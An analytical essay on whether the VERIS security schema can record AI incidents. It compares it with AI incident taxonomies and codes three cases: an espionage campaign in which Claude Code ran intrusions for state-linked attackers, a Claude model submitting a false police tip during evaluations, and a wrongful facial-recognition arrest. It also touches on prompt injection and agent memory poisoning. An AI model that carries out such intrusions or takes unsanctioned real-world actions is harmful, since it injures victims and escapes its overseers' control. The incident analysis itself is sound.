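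- **Repetition.** The same system can fail many people in the same way. News coverage of an American investigation into Tesla's Autopilot grouped together more than a dozen fatal crashes, often without enough detail to tell them apart. The AIID has proposed listing near-identical cases as "variants" of a known incident.
- **Harm to society.** YouTube's recommendations allegedly showed more election-fraud content to people who already doubted the result. This may have harmed public debate even if no individual viewer was clearly a victim.
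- **Missing facts.** Outsiders rarely know the details of the system, and sometimes the developer has lost the logs too. Whether the harm would have happened without the AI may be impossible to establish.

The Dutch case could be one incident or thousands, depending on whether an editor counts the scandal as a whole or each family separately. Neither choice is wrong, but a trend line that mixes the two would mean very little.

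Coders also disagree about the incidents themselves. CSET refined its definitions and added questions to direct annotators to the same details, which reduced the variation but did not eliminate it. Paeth and colleagues give no figure for how much remained. Annotators agreed most readily about deaths and least about intangible harm. In one case, an AI camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that an inconvenience, while others might say it distressed the referee.

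Bieringer and colleagues do give numbers. Two of them first coded 16 incidents and revised the taxonomy in light of the problems they found. Three of them then coded five incidents from existing databases. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of tags that coders share by the number of different tags they used between them:

agreement = shared tags ÷ all different tags

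If two coders each apply six tags and share five, they have used seven different tags, so the index is 5 ÷ 7, or 0.71. The mean in the test was also 0.71, and scores for the five incidents ranged from 0.65 to 0.78. The coders disagreed most about harm, a subject in which two of them had much less background than the third.

This is encouraging but weak evidence that the taxonomy would work for outsiders. The sample was only five incidents, and the coders had helped write the taxonomy. A company employee filling in the form for the first time would probably agree with them less often. The Jaccard index also does not correct for agreement by chance.

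The team also had ChatGPT code incidents from the AIID. Its agreement with the human coders was about 0.55, and they concluded that language models should only support human annotators. They do not give the version of ChatGPT or the number of incidents. Language models have improved a lot since the project began in 2024, so I don't expect the figure to hold for a current model, but someone would need to rerun the test to find out.

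### Where the schemas came from

The main documents behind these schemas name many sources, but VERIS is not among them.

| Schema | Sources its authors name | Relation to VERIS |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | CVE and other reporting practices | No link |
| CSET's framework and taxonomy | Annotation of AIID incidents, and talks with bodies such as MITRE, NIST and the OECD | Resemblance: fixed categories, near misses |
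| CSET's reporting components | AI databases and frameworks, and reporting systems in transport, healthcare and cybersecurity | Resemblance: structured fields for harm, context and response |
| OECD framework and ETSI Part 2 | OECD tools and the AIID; ETSI follows the OECD | Resemblance: fixed lists with an "Other" option |
| Bieringer and colleagues | CVE, ISO definitions, CSET's taxonomy, expert interviews | Resemblance: confidentiality, integrity and availability |
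| ETSI Part 1 | Global CVE, a decentralised relative of CVE | No link |

None of the AI incident schemas includes a statement that it borrowed from VERIS, and their similarities to it could have arisen without borrowing. Confidentiality, integrity and availability are standard security concepts, and Bieringer and colleagues take their definitions from an ISO standard. Fixed lists are the usual way to make records countable.

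Two teams surveyed security reporting but did not mention VERIS. Dixon and Frase examined CVE and the incident reporting system of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. For ISO/IEC 25870, NIST lists the security frameworks analysed so far as CVE and ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Bieringer and colleagues leave the identification of attackers to future work and remark that similar frameworks such as CVE don't cover it either. VERIS makes the actor one of its four main axes, so they would probably have mentioned it if they had worked from it.

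VERIS may still have influenced AI incident schemas informally. Paeth and colleagues note that people who run companies' AI incident programmes often come from security incident response, and some of them have presumably used VERIS. A 2026 paper on incidents involving AI agents also cites VERIS. But the documented borrowing is mostly between AI schemas. CSET built its framework on AIID incidents, the OECD drew on the AIID's taxonomies, CSET then adopted the OECD's harm types, and ETSI copied the OECD's criteria.

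A schema can also inherit gaps from the one it is based on. The OECD's criteria include intentional misuse of an AI system but have no separate field for who misused it, and ETSI's version also lacks one.

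## Can the four A's describe an AI incident?

The four A's can describe most attacks in which someone uses AI to break into an organisation. They are much worse at describing incidents in which an AI system harms someone outside the organisation that runs it, because a VERIS record is about damage to information assets. CSET's harm taxonomy covers that kind of harm in some detail but has little on how an attacker got in.

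| VERIS | Nearest counterpart in CSET's taxonomy | Lost by using only CSET | Lost by using only VERIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Developer and deployer | Motive, and whether the actor was an insider, a partner or an outsider | Who built and ran the AI system, if they did not cause the incident |
| Action | The AI system's behaviour and its link to the harm | The method, such as phishing or a stolen password | How much control humans had over the system |
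| Asset | The AI system | Other equipment, paper files and deceived employees | The system's task and inputs |
| Attribute | Tangible and intangible harm | Whether confidentiality, integrity or availability suffered | Injury, discrimination and violations of rights |
| None | The entity that experienced the harm | Nothing | People outside the victim organisation |

The last row shows the most serious gap. The victim in a VERIS record is an organisation, and VERIS has no axis for what happens to the people whose data leaks. If a hospital's triage software wrongly sends a heart-attack patient home, none of the four A's can record the harm to the patient.

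CSET has since done some work on the other gap, the lack of method. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) used more than 200 incidents from the AIID to identify six ways AI leads to harm, then checked them against a random sample of 200. Three are intentional: systems designed to harm, misuse of ordinary systems, and attacks on AI systems. The unintentional ones are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", where deploying a system in a particular setting has harmful side effects.

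These categories help a regulator decide whether to focus on developers, deployers or users, but they are too broad for a security team. "Misuse" includes both state hackers who used ChatGPT for phishing and forum users who cloned celebrities' voices. Outsiders often can't tell whether someone misused an existing model or built one to do harm.

The three cases below are real, but the codings are the author's own, not Verizon's or CSET's.

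### An espionage campaign run by AI

In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, disclosed a state-sponsored espionage campaign that AI had largely carried out. The attackers, whom Anthropic labels GTG-1002, compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how they ran Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing, and connected it to open-source hacking tools. Claude ran the commands itself and decided what to do next and which data to collect.

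| VERIS field | Value |
|---|---|
| Victim | One record for each compromised organisation, with a shared campaign identifier |
| Actor | External, state-affiliated |
| Motive | Espionage |
| Action | Hacking |
| Action varieties | Scan network, Exploit vuln |
| Vector | Other network service |
| Result | Infiltrate, Lateral movement, Exfiltrate |
| Asset | Server |
| Attribute | Confidentiality, with data disclosure "Yes" |

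This is a reasonable description of the attack. The "result" field even gives some idea of its stages, although nothing marks their order.

The doubtful value is "Hacking", which in VERIS means things a person does at a keyboard. Here a program, Claude Code, did much of that work. Hacking still seems right, because malware alters a device without its owner's consent, and Claude was running on the attackers' own machine. But someone else classifying the incident could easily choose malware. In *vcdb-merged.json*, eleven named varieties, including "Scan network" and "Exploit vuln", appear under both actions, so a count of either could be split between two categories.

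The record also leaves out AI. Version 1.3.6 of the schema has no value for AI among its varieties and vectors of hacking and malware, though version 1.4.0 may have added one. A coder could mention Claude in the notes, but analysts can't easily count free text. In the coded fields, GTG-1002 looks the same as a campaign by a team of human hackers. A victim may not mind, since it has to fix the same vulnerabilities either way, but anyone tracking AI risk loses the most important fact about the case.

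### A false tip to the police

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026), and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic disclosed in October that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use.

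Suppose the Philadelphia police code the incident, with themselves as the victim. The actor could be Claude, Anthropic or whoever started the run. VERIS allows non-human actors, since it covers floods and random chance. But coding Claude the way it codes a flood would hide the company that can prevent the incident from happening again. All three candidates are external to the police, so the choice doesn't change the top-level actor category. It does affect the actor's variety, where "Other" is probably the best value.

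The motive would be "NA", which VERIS's *Actor Variables* (2014) defines as an unintentional action. That describes Anthropic well enough, but it is less clear whether it describes a model that wrote a false tip and then submitted it.

"Error" is the least bad choice for the action. "Hacking" requires bypassing a security control, which sending a tip through a public form does not normally involve, and "Misuse" applies only to people the organisation trusts. "Social" fits poorly because there is no sign that Anthropic meant to deceive anyone, although a false tip could deceive a detective.

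It is also doubtful that anything was compromised. The Queensland Government guideline counts unauthorised insertion of data as a loss of integrity, but a tip site invites the public to insert data. VERIS treats misrepresentation as a loss of authenticity, so a strict coder could record a compromise on that basis, but the same reading would make every hoax sent through a web form a security incident.

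"Near miss" seems a better status. *Incident Tracking and Reporting*, a guide that reproduces VERIS's field notes on a California government site, tells coders to leave the attribute blank for near misses, because naming one would imply that the asset had been harmed. The status still fits loosely, since the guide equates near misses with unsuccessful attacks and nobody was attacking the police. Verizon's quality filter would exclude a case coded this way from the DBIR.

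In CSET's terms, the tip is at most a harm issue, because it could have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person. CSET's record would at least include which AI system was involved and how much freedom it had to act, the details someone would need to prevent a repeat.

### A wrongful arrest

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for shoplifting he had not committed and held him for about 30 hours. Facial recognition software had wrongly matched his driving-licence photo to an image from a shop's security camera.

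| | VERIS | CSET's taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Does it count? | No | Yes |
| People involved | Internal actor | Williams as the person harmed, police as deployer |
| What happened | Error | A facial recognition system produced a false match |
| What it affected | Server, with the attribute left blank | Williams's rights, and possibly equal treatment |
| Human control | No field | Humans decided whether to act on the match |

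The case does not qualify as an incident under VERIS because it compromised no information asset. Nobody stole data, and the software stayed available. The Queensland guideline defines integrity as being complete and unchanged from the original or authorised state. The false match was wrong from the moment the software produced it, and nobody altered it afterwards, so by this definition it did not damage the integrity of the police file. VERIS's error category includes malfunctions, but a malfunction counts as an incident only if it compromises an information asset.

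The Williams case easily meets CSET's test. Williams is an identifiable person who suffered harm, and the police would probably never have suspected him without the match. His arrest is an intangible harm under the taxonomy because it violated his rights. Williams is Black, so unequal treatment is also possible, but a single false match can't show that race caused the error. The harm came from both an AI failure and a failure of human oversight, a combination Hoffmann expects.

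A coder could still force the case into VERIS, but the record would describe an insider who made an error involving a server and would leave out the man held in the cell.

### How Verizon handled AI in the 2026 DBIR

Verizon worked with Anthropic on the 2026 DBIR to find out what attackers use AI for. Anthropic used ATT&CK techniques to classify the activity of 793 actors it had taken action against between March 2025 and February 2026. The median actor sought help with about 15 techniques, and a few sought help with 40 or 50. Guru and colleagues at Anthropic later published an analysis of 832 banned accounts, with a median of 16 techniques.

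Most of the activity was routine. The median AI-assisted technique already appeared in 55 known pieces of malware or hacking tools. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with at most one known example.

Verizon compared these figures with its VERIS-coded incident data. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network, but the share of breaches that started with phishing stayed at 16%. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful against the organisations in its dataset. Exploiting software vulnerabilities made up 32% of these techniques, and the share of breaches that started this way rose from 20% to 31% in a year. AI may have contributed to this rise, but the comparison can't show that because nothing links the banned actors to particular breaches.

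VERIS may still be able to code AI-assisted attacks. Verizon wanted to know which techniques attackers sought help with, and ATT&CK suits that question better. Much of the activity also had no victim to record in VERIS. For instance, 69% of the actors in Guru and colleagues' analysis used Claude to develop capabilities such as malware, which happens before an attack.

The exercise shows that Verizon needed outside data to study attackers' use of AI. A new VERIS field might not have helped much, because victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI. A phishing email can look the same whether a person or a model wrote it. Many coders would have to enter "Unknown", which Verizon leaves out of its percentages.

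A longer list of techniques wouldn't solve the problem either. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques across 13 of ATT&CK's 14 tactics, much like dozens of medium-risk actors, yet it received the maximum score of 100 on Anthropic's risk scale. It differed from them because Claude chained the techniques together on its own, and ATT&CK has no identifier for that. Anthropic is discussing possible changes with MITRE.

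Verizon also examined "shadow AI", employees' use of unauthorised AI services. In data from tools that detect leaks, it was the third most common non-malicious insider action, and its share had quadrupled in a year. Employees most often uploaded source code. If this exposed the code, VERIS could easily describe the case as misuse by an internal actor with a loss of confidentiality. But the four A's would be the same if the employee had emailed the code to a friend.

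### What reports on AI agents need

Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts from universities and industry to work out what a report should contain when someone compromises an AI agent. The contributors include McGregor and Paeth, who have worked on the AIID, and Frase, who helped write CSET's framework. Their preliminary scheme has 17 elements, most of which come under five headings:

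| What to record | Why it matters | Nearest VERIS field |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory: the agent's messages, reasoning and actions over time | An attack can develop over many steps | Free-text summary |
| Memory: what the agent read and wrote, and where the data came from | An attacker can plant an instruction that takes effect later | None |
| Tool use: which tools the agent had, which it used and how | A safe tool can do damage if an attacker has manipulated the agent | Vector, in part |
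| Autonomy: how much the design allowed and how much the agent exercised | It shows whether a human approved the harmful step | None |
| Delegation: who started the task and whose permissions the agent used | It helps trace the cause to a user, another agent or a tool | Actor, in part |

The scheme separates what an agent could do from what it did. A coding agent may be able to publish code by itself, but if a person pressed "approve" before it exposed private data, the lesson is different than if the agent had acted alone. Some evidence also disappears quickly. The EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but an attacker who gradually poisons an agent's memory might go unnoticed for longer.

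To protect privacy, Pustozerova and colleagues recommend that standardised reports avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough for each to contain a sufficient number of reports. They cite VERIS as an example of such a framework. If only one report combines a small Norwegian hospital, a particular agent and an unusual attack, a competitor or journalist may be able to identify the hospital.

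This is hard to reconcile with the 17 elements, which include complete message histories and authentication tokens. Even a little extra detail reduces the number of reports in each category. If 1,000 reports were each assigned to one of the 315 cells in the VERIS grid and spread evenly, each cell would have about three. Splitting every cell by five levels of autonomy would leave an average of less than one. Real incidents cluster, so common attacks would still have plenty of reports, but rare incidents would be easier to identify.

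The two demands are compatible if different people see different levels of detail. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish the evidence an organisation keeps from what it discloses, and suggest separate levels of detail for public release, for reproducing an incident and for court cases. A company could keep the full log and publish only that a human had approved the agent's action. Autonomy is fairly easy to summarise in a few levels, as CSET's taxonomy already does, but a trajectory loses its order when it is reduced to a set of VERIS categories.

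Publishing only totals is not completely safe either. Someone could submit carefully designed reports and use the published totals to infer details of a competitor's incident. An attacker might cause an incident to force the victim to file a mandatory report that reveals its secrets. Pustozerova and colleagues leave open how much detail to disclose and which fields to make mandatory.

### Extend VERIS or link to it?

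The reasons to extend VERIS are mostly practical. Security teams already have VERIS tools and years of VERIS records. Verizon keeps the lists of values in a separate file, which it can update more often than the schema, and it invites users to suggest changes. Verizon could add "AI agent" as a vector, for example, or "AI model" as a variety of asset.

Another candidate is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads. It resembles a social action because the attacker deceives the target, but social actions exploit people, and Verizon's definition of the person asset includes the remark "No AI chatbots allowed." Prompt injection probably belongs under hacking, although the 1.3.6 list has no specific value for it there.

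Adding new values to VERIS would not change its test for what counts as an incident. The Williams arrest would still not qualify, however many kinds of AI Verizon added. Including it would mean changing that test, and the new totals would no longer be comparable with the old ones. Even smaller changes affect the figures. When Verizon moved some remote-access devices from the server category to the network category, the network share of the previous year's breaches rose from 0.3% to 1.5%. Verizon knew which devices were involved in those breaches, but it can't add AI to old records if nobody recorded whether the attacker used it.

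The alternative is a separate schema for AI harm, with a shared identifier that links each harm record to a VERIS record when there is one. Separate schemas make sense because the two kinds of report have different triggers. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents depends on harm, not on security compromise. The theft of a model that hurts nobody would need only a VERIS record, while the Williams arrest would need only a harm record. An attack that tampered with a hospital's AI and injured a patient would need both.

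The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's links between VERIS and ATT&CK are a precedent for linking two schemas. Verizon has also published its own link, the VERIS Common Attack Framework, which extends ATT&CK with techniques for the VERIS actions that ATT&CK doesn't cover. So linking two schemas can include filling the gaps between them.

But a link is useful only if someone fills in both records, and the AIID's coders have already struggled to keep up with its two main taxonomies. The two systems also count incidents differently. If GTG-1002 had compromised ten organisations, VERIS would have ten records, while an AI incident database might have a single entry for the campaign. A shared campaign identifier would connect them, but analysts would still have to decide whether to count one incident or ten.

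Linking still looks better for harm because it leaves both definitions of an incident unchanged. For attacks, new VERIS values would be simpler, and a security team could use them without learning a second schema. Verizon could add them whether or not anyone builds the link.
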